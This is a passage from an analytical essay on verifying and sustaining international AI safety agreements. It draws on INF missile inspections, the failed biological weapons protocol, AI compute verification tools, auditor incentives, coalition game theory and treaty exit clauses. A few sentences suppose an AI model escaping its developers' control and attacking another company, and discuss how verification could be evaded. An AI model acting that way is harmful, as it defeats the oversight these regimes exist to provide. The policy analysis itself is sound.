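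The hardest case was a factory at Votkinsk, west of the Ural Mountains, which had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still assembling the permitted SS-25. The two missiles had similar first stages, and their canisters were close in size and weight. But the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. Up to 30 American inspectors could live beside the factory, patrol its perimeter and watch its gates day and night, but they could not go inside. They weighed and measured large rail cars leaving the factory, and used an imaging device to measure the missile inside. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a rocket-motor factory in Magna, Utah.

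The inspectors could therefore tell which type of missile was leaving without learning how the SS-25 worked. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes another device with the same advantage, a detector that distinguished the two missiles by the neutrons they gave off. In the company example, this is like keeping *p* at 0.5 while reducing *E* from 25 to 5, which allows any penalty between 102 and 383.

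The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017). The Federation of American Scientists reports that 1,846 of them were Soviet and that 129 American inspection teams helped check the eliminations during the first three years. The agreement probably had other causes besides better inspection design. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and Soviet leaders concluded that their generals had been resisting inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence.

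The INF Treaty's later collapse shows the difference between detecting a violation and punishing it. The United States complained from at least 2013 that Russia was breaking the treaty, which Russia denied, and the United States withdrew in 2019, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*. The treaty's Special Verification Commission met in 2016 and 2017, but the 2016 meeting made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The United States considered building comparable missiles, but using this main penalty meant giving up the restraint it wanted to preserve.

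The right to keep inspectors at the factory gates lasted 13 years at most and had expired long before then. Keeping them there might not have helped, since Russia could have built a new missile at another factory. But an AI safety regime would face the same difficulty if its rules outlasted its inspections.

### The failed protocol on biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides no way to verify compliance. In 1995, its members began negotiating a protocol to strengthen it, but the talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001 (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*).

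*Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, a joint article published in August 2000 by Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, set out where the drug industry association PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists agreed. Both supported annual declarations by facilities that could make either medicines or weapons, and investigations when there was evidence of a violation. They disagreed about visits without such evidence, which the scientists thought essential. The industry feared that these visits would expose its trade secrets and harm the reputation of any factory inspected. Congress had noted in the Foreign Relations Authorization Act of November 1999 that losing a single strain of bacteria during an inspection could cost a company billions of dollars.

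The two groups also agreed on ways to reduce the risk. Under "managed access", a facility negotiates what inspectors may see and must make every reasonable effort to answer their questions by other means. Klotz and colleagues wanted the site's manager to decide what was confidential, and companies to comment on proposed inspectors before the government accepted them. Such rules lower *E*, but they can also lower *p*, because a manager with something to hide can call it a trade secret.

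The American government went further than the industry, arguing in effect that *p* would stay low however high *E* rose. In the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), the negotiator Donald Mahley argued that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce reliable information, because thousands or tens of thousands of American facilities could be relevant and their number and locations kept changing. He said chemical weapons are easier to monitor because their ingredients are toxic and corrosive and come from a limited number of recognisable plants.

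Mahley also argued that inspectors could infer a company's market size from its production capacity, and that a competitor could make a false accusation that was expensive to disprove. The risk of false accusation falls under *q* as well as *E*, because an innocent company may lose business before it can clear its name.

Many governments judged the protocol differently. Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that statements on behalf of more than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks had supported using the chairman's text as the basis for a final decision. There were also obstacles besides commercial secrets. Mahley objected that the protocol would expose American research on defences against biological weapons, and some delegations wanted to use the talks to end export controls. The failure fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, but it doesn't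 show that the exposure of secrets was decisive on its own.

### What outsiders can verify about AI

AI development resembles the missile case because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, usually in large data centres that are hard to hide. But it also resembles the biological case, because the same chips can run a permitted program or a forbidden one, and nobody can tell which by looking at the building.

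Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that a developer has described its declared work accurately and that it isn't doing other work in secret. Both checks have to succeed, because even a perfect check on a declared model would not detect an undeclared one in another building.

Tools for checking declared work are the most advanced. "Confidential computing" uses security features in some recent AI chips to run a program on data that an inspector can't see. The developer and the inspector both examine the program before it runs on the developer's private data. The inspector then receives the result and evidence that the agreed program produced it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which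 each party kept its own data private. He thinks the approach could work on a large scale now, and that developers could use it to give outside auditors access to much more than a model's answers.

The inspector may also need to keep its tests secret. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may itself contain dangerous information, and a developer that sees the questions in advance can train its model to pass. Confidential computing can protect both the developer's secrets and the inspector's. It could also return only a pass or a fail, which would reduce the danger in Armstrong's model that rivals learn one another's capabilities and race harder.

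Other methods check that a developer has used the model it claims. A full cryptographic proof that a model produced a given answer can take minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces this to milliseconds by checking a few random parts of the calculation. The result is approximate, and the method assumes that the developer trained the model correctly. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) extends checking to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The provider records intermediate results and their digital fingerprints, and the customer recalculates a selected part inside protected hardware. If the provider has substituted another model, the results don't match.

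Finding undeclared work is harder. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record all the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips. Inspectors would still need a way to establish from those records that the developer had followed the rules. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) explores electrical measurements instead, using recordings from one Nvidia H200 chip that include training hidden among the ordinary work of answering users. A test on one chip doesn't show that the method would work in a data centre whose owner is trying to deceive the inspectors.

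Several more ambitious proposals don't yet exist as working systems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that research is still needed on proofs of how a developer trained a model and on tamper-proof enclosures with a separate processor that records what a chip does. No one has built a prototype of a system that would require several parties to approve a training run cryptographically. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around most hardware-based methods until engineers make substantial progress.

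Methods that rely on people are available sooner. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, and inspectors can interview staff. How well these methods work depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are to the company. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects such low-tech methods to be critical if governments need verification soon. It also recommends building AI data centres away from other data centres and sensitive military sites, so that inspectors would see fewer unrelated secrets. This would lower *E* without new technology.

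How much protection a regime needs depends on who might steal the secrets. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but doubts that it could withstand a serious attack by the United States or China. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) outlines a stronger arrangement, in which a developer's hardware creates a fingerprint of each calculation. The fingerprint commits the developer to the calculation's contents without revealing them. The developer later takes the data to a secure data centre that both sides oversee, where computers confirm that the data match the fingerprint, run the agreed tests and release only the verdict. Harack expects a complete system to need a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

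A neutral inspector could serve a similar purpose by reporting only whether a member had complied. Coe and Vaynman warn that this works only if both sides believe the inspector is impartial and can keep secrets. The United States reportedly used United Nations inspections in Iraq to spy. Developers could have the same worry about evaluators who work inside their offices, especially those who might later work for a rival.

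None of these tools can establish that a model is safe. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that experts on both sides can confirm, whereas AI has no comparable measurement that reveals harmful behaviour before it occurs. An inspector may be able to prove that a developer's model passed a particular test, but the model could still be dangerous if the test is poor. A limit on the computing power used in training would be easier to verify than a requirement that a model be safe, though it might do less to prevent harm.

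### How to pay auditors

The value of *p* also depends on whether auditors have a reason to look carefully. *Both eyes open* (Bova and colleagues, 2024) extends Han's model of the AI race by adding auditors who choose how much to invest in their work. In the model, a careful auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time but earns 1 unit less than a careless auditor, who never catches anyone. Companies can see whether their auditor is careful before they decide whether to be safe, but the government can't, so it has to rely on payments that reward careful auditors.

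In the model, paying auditors a bounty for each violation they catch fails to keep companies safe. When auditors are careful, companies behave safely, so there are no violations to catch and auditors earn no bounties. Auditors then save money by becoming careless, and companies go back to being unsafe. A larger bounty doesn't solve the problem, because careful auditors would still find no violations.

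Bova and colleagues recommend paying every auditor in advance and taking the money back only if the auditor misses a violation that it should have caught. With a payment of 1.2, careful auditors earn 0.2 after their extra costs of 1, because the companies they audit behave safely and the auditors keep the payment. Companies with careless auditors break the rules, so those auditors lose the payment and earn nothing. Any payment above 1 therefore makes care worthwhile, provided that companies behave safely when their auditors are careful. If companies are unsafe regardless, careful auditors also miss some violations, and a payment of 1.2 isn't enough to cover their costs.

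The main simulations have 50 AI companies. With about 10, the payments improved safety less, which matters because there are only a few frontier developers. The scheme also depends on the government discovering violations that auditors missed. That is plausible if a model escapes and attacks another company, but much less so if a developer quietly skips a test and nothing goes wrong.

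## How large a voluntary coalition can become

Good inspections can deter a regime's members from cheating, but they don't cover a developer that never joins. Economists have studied how many parties will join an agreement when nobody can force them to join or stay. They call the parties that join and act together a coalition. They first developed the theory for companies that fix prices and later applied it to countries that share a polluted atmosphere.

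### Why some cartels hold together

When some of the firms in an industry form a cartel, they produce less to raise the price. Firms outside the cartel sell at the same high price without cutting their output, so they earn more than the members. But a member would not necessarily gain by leaving, because its departure would weaken the cartel and lower the price, as d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) point out in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*. A member should therefore compare its present profit with what it would earn outside a smaller cartel.

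A cartel is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. For a cartel with *k* members, the two conditions are:

Internal: outsider's profit with *k* − 1 members ≤ member's profit with *k*

External: member's profit with *k* + 1 members ≤ outsider's profit with *k*

d'Aspremont and colleagues prove that an industry with a limited number of identical firms always has at least one stable cartel. Start with a single member and let outsiders join one at a time, as long as each gains by it. A firm that gained by joining has no reason to leave again, so the process ends in a stable cartel, either when the next firm prefers to stay out or when every firm has joined.

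However, the stable cartel may be small. In the paper's numerical example, it has three members whenever the industry has at least four firms. With ten firms, those three earn 2.3% more than they would under competition, and the seven outsiders earn 4.7% more. A cartel of all ten would raise every firm's profit by 33%, but each would then gain by leaving.

### Ten parties and one precaution

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) applies this reasoning to treaties, which no outside authority can enforce. An agreement is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett used two models, one of them a repeated game in which the parties can renegotiate, and both suggest that such agreements can achieve little.

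Suppose ten equal parties can each spend 10 on a precaution that is worth 3 to every party, including the one that pays. A party acting alone would spend 10 to gain 3, so it does nothing. Coalition members also count the benefit to one another. Three members would together gain 9 from each precaution, so they don't act either. Four would gain 12, so all four pay. Each member then receives 4 × 3 = 12 and spends 10, for a net gain of 2. Each of the six outsiders receives 12 and spends nothing.

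This coalition is stable. A member that left would get 0 instead of 2, because the other three would stop. An outsider that joined would get 5 × 3 − 10 = 5 instead of 12. A coalition of five is not stable, because a member that left would get 12 instead of 5 while the other four carried on. Full cooperation would give each party 10 × 3 − 10 = 20, but a party that left would get 27.

If the precaution costs 28 instead, nine members would together gain only 27 from each one, so they would stop taking precautions if the tenth party left. All ten therefore join, and each nets 30 − 28 = 2. In general, the stable coalition size in this kind of game is the precaution's cost divided by its benefit to one party, rounded up (Karp and Simon, 2012, *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*).

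| Cost | Stable coalition | Each member nets | Each outsider nets | Total gain | Total gain if all ten paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 52 | 260 |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 80 | 200 |
| 16 | 6 | 2 | 18 | 84 | 140 |
| 22 | 8 | 2 | 24 | 64 | 80 |
| 28 | 10 | 2 | – | 20 | 20 |

This is Barrett's paradox, in which voluntary coalitions are large where they achieve little. A later paper, *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998), finds that all of the world's 200 or so countries can sustain full cooperation only when the total gain from it is small. "Small" here means small relative to the cost, so all ten parties would still join if every amount in the last row were a thousand times larger.

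A universal coalition can also produce a smaller total gain than a narrow one. Four members produce a total gain of 80 when the precaution costs 10, while ten members produce only 20 when it costs 28. A lower cost can even reduce the total gain. If the cost falls from 16 to 10, two members leave and the gain drops from 84 to 80. This problem disappears only when the cost falls below 3, because each party then takes the precaution in its own interest.

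The parties could try to prevent free riding by agreeing that all of them will stop taking the precaution if anyone leaves. When the precaution costs 10, a party that believed this would stay, since it would lose 20 by leaving. But the remaining nine would each lose 17 by carrying out the threat, so they would do better to continue without the leaver. Barrett assumes that the members can meet and reconsider, so a threat can keep a party in only if the others would still want to carry it out after that party left. A minimum-participation clause, under which an agreement binds no one until enough parties have joined, is one attempt to make such a threat believable.

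Barrett also concludes that a coalition that can deter members from leaving needs no further penalty for cheating, because the worst a cheating member can do is stop contributing, which is what it would do if it left. This assumes that the other members notice the cheating, so the regime still needs inspections.

### How far the pessimism depends on the model

A party in the ten-party example either contributes in full or does nothing, but a developer can choose, for instance, how many weeks to spend on testing. Suppose an effort of *q* is worth *q* to each of the ten parties, and the party making it gives up *q*²/2. If all ten act alone, each makes an effort of 1 and nets 9.5. In a coalition of *n*, each member makes an effort of *n*, because it counts the benefit to all the members.

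The largest stable coalition then has three members. Each member nets 11.5 and each outsider nets 15.5, but all ten would net 50 each if they all cooperated. Karp and Simon prove that no stable coalition can have more than three members in any such game where benefits add up and the cost of each extra unit of effort rises steadily or at a growing rate.

They also show that the limit disappears if costs rise in steps. Suppose that the parties in the earlier example can take a stronger precaution, which costs 82 and is worth 9 to each party, as well as the one that costs 10 and is worth 3. Each use of the stronger precaution would bring ten members a total of 90 but nine members only 81, so it is worth adopting only if everyone belongs. With all ten in the coalition, each nets 20 from the weaker precaution and 8 from the stronger one. If one left, the other nine would keep the weaker precaution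 and drop the stronger one, so the leaver would get 27 instead of 28. All ten therefore stay and achieve the full possible gain. However, the coalition of four is also still stable, so the parties could get stuck there.

Karp and Simon argue from such results that economists have been too quick to tell policymakers that an agreement needs punishments to succeed. They also mention laboratory studies that moderately support the prediction of low participation in the simplest version of the game. Their own result predicts large coalitions only for some technologies, depending in particular on whether one more member would lead the others to do much more.

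A coalition can also attract more members by asking less of them. If the members in the *q*²/2 example promise only half the effort that would be best for them as a group, the stable coalition grows from three to six. Each member makes the same effort as in the smaller coalition, 3, but members now net 17.5 and outsiders 21.5. But once the six have joined, they could raise their net gain to 22 each by doubling their effort, and a party that expected this would stay out.

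### The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement

Climate treaties provide a rough test of the paradox. *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems* (Finus, 2004) lists 186 parties to the UN climate convention of 1992, which sets no specific emission limits. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did set limits, but only 38 industrialised countries originally accepted them. Together they were to cut emissions to 5.2% below 1990 levels in 2008–2012. Developing countries could join without accepting a limit.

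The United States negotiated a 7% emissions cut and signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Canada ratified a 6% cut, but its emissions were well above the target when it gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011. Barrett had pointed out by 1998 that the protocol contained nothing to deter free riders, unlike the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries outside it.

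Kyoto's effect on emissions is hard to determine. Finus reports that the few studies available in 2004 found the promised cuts to be close to what countries would have made in their own interest. But those studies were done before the limits took effect, so they could assess only the promises. Comparing later emissions with 1990 levels is also misleading, because emissions in Russia and neighbouring countries fell sharply when Soviet industry collapsed in the early 1990s. Those countries could meet a target based on 1990 without a climate policy.

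Kyoto fits the theory only loosely, because thirty-eight countries accepted limits, far more than three. A defender of the theory would reply that so many did so because the limits required little of them, and Finus's evidence supports this. But a defender could explain away any large coalition this way, so a proper test needs an independent measure of what each treaty requires.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 went further in seeking broad participation. Each country sets its own target, and nearly every country joined. The agreement aims to keep global warming well below 2°C, but Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) observe in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* that countries have pledged less than this goal requires. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026.

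In the ten-party example, a member stays because the others would stop if it left. No other country left the Paris Agreement when the United States first did, so the United States lost little of the benefit of other countries' cuts. National targets did not depend on one another, which helped the agreement survive the departure but also gave the United States less reason to stay.

Negotiations among fewer countries might achieve more. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* recommends limiting talks to the twenty or so largest emitters. In the model it describes, emissions would fall even if those countries split into two or three competing treaties.

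### When everyone fears the same threshold

So far, we have assumed that each precaution makes everyone a little safer. If disaster instead strikes at a known point, the incentives change and the game becomes an assurance game. For example, if nine neighbours have piled up 135 of the 150 sandbags needed to hold back a flood, the tenth has a good reason to bring the last 15.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how collective action depends on knowing where the threshold lies. They put 500 students in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each player in the group, but if the group fell short of the threshold, each player lost €15. Each player first announced a nonbinding target for the group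 and a nonbinding personal pledge, then contributed.

In the simplest version, the threshold was exactly 150 chips. If each player contributed 15, everyone received €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody contributed. In the other versions, a computer drew the threshold at random from a range around 150 after the players had chosen.

The theory predicts how wide that range can be before cooperation fails. A player's last expensive chip costs a net €0.95 after the €0.05 it returns. If the range is *R* chips wide, the chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1/*R*, so it is worth buying only if 15/*R* is at least 0.95, or *R* is at most about 15.8. The players should therefore be able to avoid disaster when the threshold lies between 145 and 155, a range of 10, but not between 140 and 160, a range of 20.

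| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who contributed at least their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results closely match the prediction. In the 145–155 version, the six groups that did not make certain of avoiding disaster still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. In the 140–160 version, disaster occurred every time. Players beyond the dividing line contributed more than the zero that the theory predicts, but most of the cheap chips cost them almost nothing.

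Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a warning could restore cooperation partway through an experiment. 240 people in groups of six contributed money toward a threshold over ten rounds, and if a group fell short, its members lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew from the start that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and after five rounds some of these groups received a warning that narrowed the range.

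Total contributions reached $120 in nine of the ten groups that knew the threshold and in three of the ten that received no warning. They also reached $120 in four of the ten groups warned that the threshold lay between $84 and $156, and in seven of the ten warned that it lay between $108 and $132. The difference between seven and three is not statistically significant with so few groups, but the narrower warning clearly raised contributions in the later rounds. Still, only two of the ten groups that received the narrower warning contributed the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety.

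AI developers have no agreed threshold of this kind. They disagree about how capable a model must be before it could escape their control, and some doubt that any model will. The experiments suggest that research on this question may have little effect until it greatly narrows the disagreement. A treaty limit on computing power would not have the same effect as a real threshold, because exceeding it would not automatically cause a disaster.

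The formula also implies that cooperation can survive more uncertainty about the threshold when the disaster would be worse. If the loss in Barrett and Dannenberg's game were €30 instead of €15, the dividing line would move from 15.8 to 31.6, and cooperation should survive even if the threshold could lie anywhere between 135 and 165. But a company can lose no more than it is worth, however many other people a disaster would harm, so its directors may behave as though the loss were much smaller than it is.

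### What changes with AI developers

AI developers differ from the parties in these models in four ways that seem especially important. One is that there are few frontier developers. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* concludes that cooperation can bring large gains when only a few countries share a problem, and cites the four-party North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty as a success.

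In the earlier four-developer example, each precaution cost 10 million dollars and was worth 4 million to each developer. The stable coalition has three members, who net 2 million each, while the fourth developer nets 12 million. This coalition achieves three-quarters of the possible gain, compared with 40% in the ten-party example. But every developer would prefer to be the fourth, and a model of identical parties cannot predict which one will be. All four may put off joining in the hope that the other three will go ahead.

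Developers also differ in how much they gain from precautions. Suppose that each precaution costs 10 million and is worth 8 million to the largest developer, 4 million to the second and 2 million to each of the others. The two largest together gain 12 million from each precaution, which exceeds its cost. But if each pays for one precaution, the largest nets 6 million and the second loses 2 million, so the second will join only if the largest compensates it. Inequality can therefore break up a coalition that would otherwise work, or give a rich developer a reason to pay others to join.

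Research on climate agreements gives mixed evidence on how large a voluntary coalition can become. Vosooghi, Arvaniti and van der Ploeg find that unequal countries that anticipate how others will respond can sustain much larger coalitions than the standard theory allows. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier threshold experiment in which rich players who had started by contributing nothing continued to contribute much less than poor ones. When players could announce what they intended to give, the rich offered to make up the difference and groups reached the threshold more often.

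A lead in AI may be worth more than a share of the market, which would strengthen the incentive to stay outside a coalition. In the ten-party example, an outsider saves only the 10 that a member pays. In an AI race like the one Han and colleagues model, it would also gain at the expense of its more careful rivals.

This rivalry could make full cooperation easier to sustain. Suppose that each member also loses 20 to each outsider whenever the members take the precaution. If one of the ten parties left, the other nine would each net 27 − 10 − 20 = −3, so they would stop taking the precaution. The party that left would then get nothing, compared with 20 if it stayed. The rivalry therefore makes the members' threat to stop credible, which it was not before.

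But if the other nine kept up their precautions, the leaver would make 207, with 27 coming from those precautions and 180 from the business the nine lost. If the nine took more than about a tenth of the period to notice and respond, the leaver would come out ahead. Rivalry therefore helps only if developers can quickly see what their rivals are doing and a leaver can't keep the lead it gains before they respond.

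Barrett warns against applying his theory to companies without care, because companies that are legally allowed to cooperate can sign contracts that courts enforce. Such a contract would deal with a member that leaves early or cheats, but not with a developer that refuses to sign.

For some dangers, a single outsider could undo the whole gain. If nine developers keep a dangerous model private and a tenth publishes a similar one, anyone can download it. This is like the version of the four-developer example in which all must act. If ten parties each pay 10 for precautions that are worth 30 to each of them only when all ten take part, each gains 20. Full cooperation is stable because a party that left would lose that gain.

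However, the agreement now depends on its least willing party. If one developer thinks the danger is exaggerated and values the precautions at only 9, it won't pay 10 for them, and the other nine lose 180 between them. The nine could easily make up the difference of 1, but a developer that knew they needed it to join could demand almost 20 from each of them. A company that later learned to build an equally dangerous model could make the same demand.

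## Commitments that depend on others, and the right to leave

A developer that would take a precaution if its rivals did may still be afraid to go first. It can protect itself with a conditional commitment, a promise that binds only while named others do the same. Under an assurance contract, such promises take effect only if enough parties make them. Many crowdfunding sites work this way, taking no money from backers unless the project reaches its target. Similarly, a treaty with a minimum-participation clause takes effect only if enough countries join.

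### How a condition changes the decision

In the version of the four-developer example where all four must act, a developer that pays for the precaution nets 6 million dollars if the other three pay too, and loses 10 million if any of them doesn't. Paying is worthwhile only if the developer thinks the chance that all three will pay is above 10/16, or 62.5%. If it treats their decisions as independent and equally likely, it has to be about 86% sure of each one.

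Now suppose the developers can sign a contract that obliges all of them to pay, but only if all four sign.

| What the other three do | It signs | It does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| All sign | 6 | 0 |
| At least one refuses | 0 | 0 |

The developer cannot lose by signing, even if it does not trust the others. Once all four have signed, none of them wants to break the contract, because the precaution fails without every developer's share. The weak point is the second row, where a developer that expects somebody to refuse gains nothing by signing and may not bother. In 1998, the economist Alexander Tabarrok suggested that the organiser pay a small bonus to everyone who signed if the contract fails, so that signing is the better choice in both rows.

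The same table applies to the prisoner's dilemma if somebody can make the signatories pay. A developer can no longer make 12 million by letting the others carry the cost, because its refusal cancels the contract. But the contract fails if nobody can see who has paid. After signing, a developer that secretly doesn't pay makes 12 million instead of 6 million if the others pay, and avoids a loss of 6 million if they don't, so all four cheat. A promise to pay "as long as the others do" doesn't help, because no developer can tell whether the others have stopped paying.

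Slow detection is nearly as bad. Suppose the payoffs recur every month for two years, and the other three developers stop paying for good once they discover a cheat. A developer that cheats from the start makes 12 million a month until the others find out, and nothing afterwards. It would make 6 million a month by being honest, so it earns more by cheating if it can hide for more than a year. If discovery takes three months, it can also wait and cheat in the last three without being punished.

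### Optional pledges in a race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds conditional pledges to Han's model of a race between two developers. Before the race, each developer can offer to play safe throughout, and the pledge takes effect only if both agree. Only developers that break a pledge are sanctioned, so one that openly refuses to make one can take risks without punishment.

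Developers that make this offer drop their own precautions if the rival refuses, so a rival that refuses no longer gets an easy win over a slower competitor. With the figures used earlier, two safe developers each earn about 50 per step, and two unsafe ones each earn about 75 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk of losing everything. A developer therefore earns more by refusing only when *p* is below a third, the same range in which unsafe play is better for the two developers together. At a *p* of 0.5, for example, a developer that refuses earns 37.5 instead of 50.

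A developer could still make 75 by signing and then cheating, so the pledge needs a sanction. In one setting, the honest developer slows itself from a speed of 1 to 0.7 to cut the cheater's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, and then wins. An outside institution can impose the sanction instead. Han and colleagues report that pledges backed by either kind of sanction lead to good outcomes throughout short races, whereas punishing all unsafe play also deters risk-taking that would have benefited both racers.

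The result depends on quick detection. In the model, the honest developer notices a broken pledge after one step of a race that takes about a hundred. The model also matches developers in pairs. In a group of five with the same rule, a single refusal would release the other four from their pledges.

### A threshold of 44

In the four-developer dilemma, if a contract needs only three signatures, each developer hopes the other three will sign so that it can stay out. Requiring all four signatures gives each developer 6 million and so seems best, though it also lets any one developer block the contract.

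The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It comes into force only after 44 named states ratify it. These are the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Even if each had an independent 98% chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would do so would be only 41%.

Some of the states that must ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty before it can enter into force were never likely to do so. India announced during the talks that it would not sign and objected to being on the list of required states. Britain, China and Russia were among those that insisted on including it, because they did not want to give up testing while India stayed free to test. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but did not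 ratify. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted to mirror the American position. The treaty is still not in force, although more than 170 other states have ratified it.

As its supporters wanted, the clause ensured that no nuclear power had to accept a legal ban while a rival stayed free to test. The treaty has been of some use even without entering into force. Its monitoring stations already operate and detected North Korea's tests, and most nuclear states have observed testing moratoriums since the 1990s. But no state can demand an on-site inspection until the last required state ratifies.

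The Kyoto Protocol's threshold was easier to meet. It required ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised ones that together produced 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The protocol could therefore come into force in 2005 without the United States, although the American refusal made Russia's ratification indispensable and gave Russia a strong bargaining position. An AI regime could similarly take effect once its members held, for example, 80% of the computing power used for frontier training. Only a developer with more than a fifth of the total could then block the regime alone.

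### Why members want a way out

Suppose a safety agreement is worth $6 million to a developer in normal conditions, but would cost it $30 million if an outsider caught up while the developer was bound by the rules. If the chance of an outsider catching up is 20%, the developer expects to lose $1.2 million by joining, so it stays out. If a right to leave cut the $30 million loss to $5 million, the developer would expect to gain $3.8 million and would join.

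The other members have the same right, however. If each of four developers has an independent 20% chance of leaving, there is only a 41% chance that all four stay. An agreement that needs all of them would usually fail, and developers that foresaw this might not join. Requiring notice helps by giving the remaining members time to adjust, but a long notice period weakens the protection that made joining attractive.

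The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Any party could end the treaty for all five by giving two years' notice, but not before the last day of 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended on the earliest date allowed.

In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan limited their smaller warships, but France and Italy did not accept those limits. The three members therefore added an "escalator clause". If a member thought an outsider's new ships threatened its security, it could exceed its limit after telling the other two by how much and why. The other two could then build more in proportion.

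The United States, Britain and France kept a version of the clause in a new treaty in 1936, which Japan refused to join. In February 1938, Japan would not say whether it was building battleships above the treaty's maximum of 35,000 tons, and the members responded by raising the maximum to 45,000. The clause let them do this without giving up the rest of the treaty, including their exchange of building plans. But it did not restrain Japan, whose battleship *Yamato* exceeded 60,000 tons, and it raised the limit for everyone else.

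New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. It took effect in 2011 for ten years, with one possible extension of up to five. Either side could also leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, but neither did. The two governments agreed the extension only days before the deadline in 2021. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation, which stopped inspections and exchanges of data, though it promised to stay within the limits on numbers. A fixed term makes joining less daunting, but members who want to keep the treaty must renew their agreement by a date set many years earlier, whatever their relations are like by then.

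### Ending an agreement to limit AI

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how a treaty that caps the computing power used to train AI models should end. He assumes that China and the members of NATO sign, that some weaker states do not, and that no signatory can switch off another's data centres. Under these assumptions, the main deterrent to breaking the treaty is damage to a state's reputation.

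None of the arms-control and environmental treaties Finke examined defines when its purpose has been achieved and its restrictions can end. Most only regulate how a dissatisfied member may leave. He compares several conditions for raising the cap. A fixed date is easy to verify but is unrelated to whether AI has become safer, and companies that expect the treaty to lapse can spend the final months preparing to race. Evidence of progress in safety research would track the danger better, but governments may disagree about whether researchers have made enough. A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence that more powerful systems are safe, and somebody who wanted the cap to stay could cause an accident on purpose.

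He recommends a five-year treaty and a new organisation that would spend those years working out the conditions for relaxing it. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. The weakness is that an extension needs agreement, so a government that wants to be free of the cap only has to wait until the five years are up and refuse to extend the treaty.

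Members could also leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose this period because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and he wanted signatories to be able to respond before an outsider with a new stock of chips catches up. He would drop the right to leave if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and disputed withdrawals from other treaties. For example, North Korea said it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many members do not recognise its withdrawal.

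Four months is short by diplomatic standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that other researchers had examined, according to Finke. But it is quite long in AI, given his estimate that America leads China by only about seven months.

### When a company's safeguards depend on its rivals'

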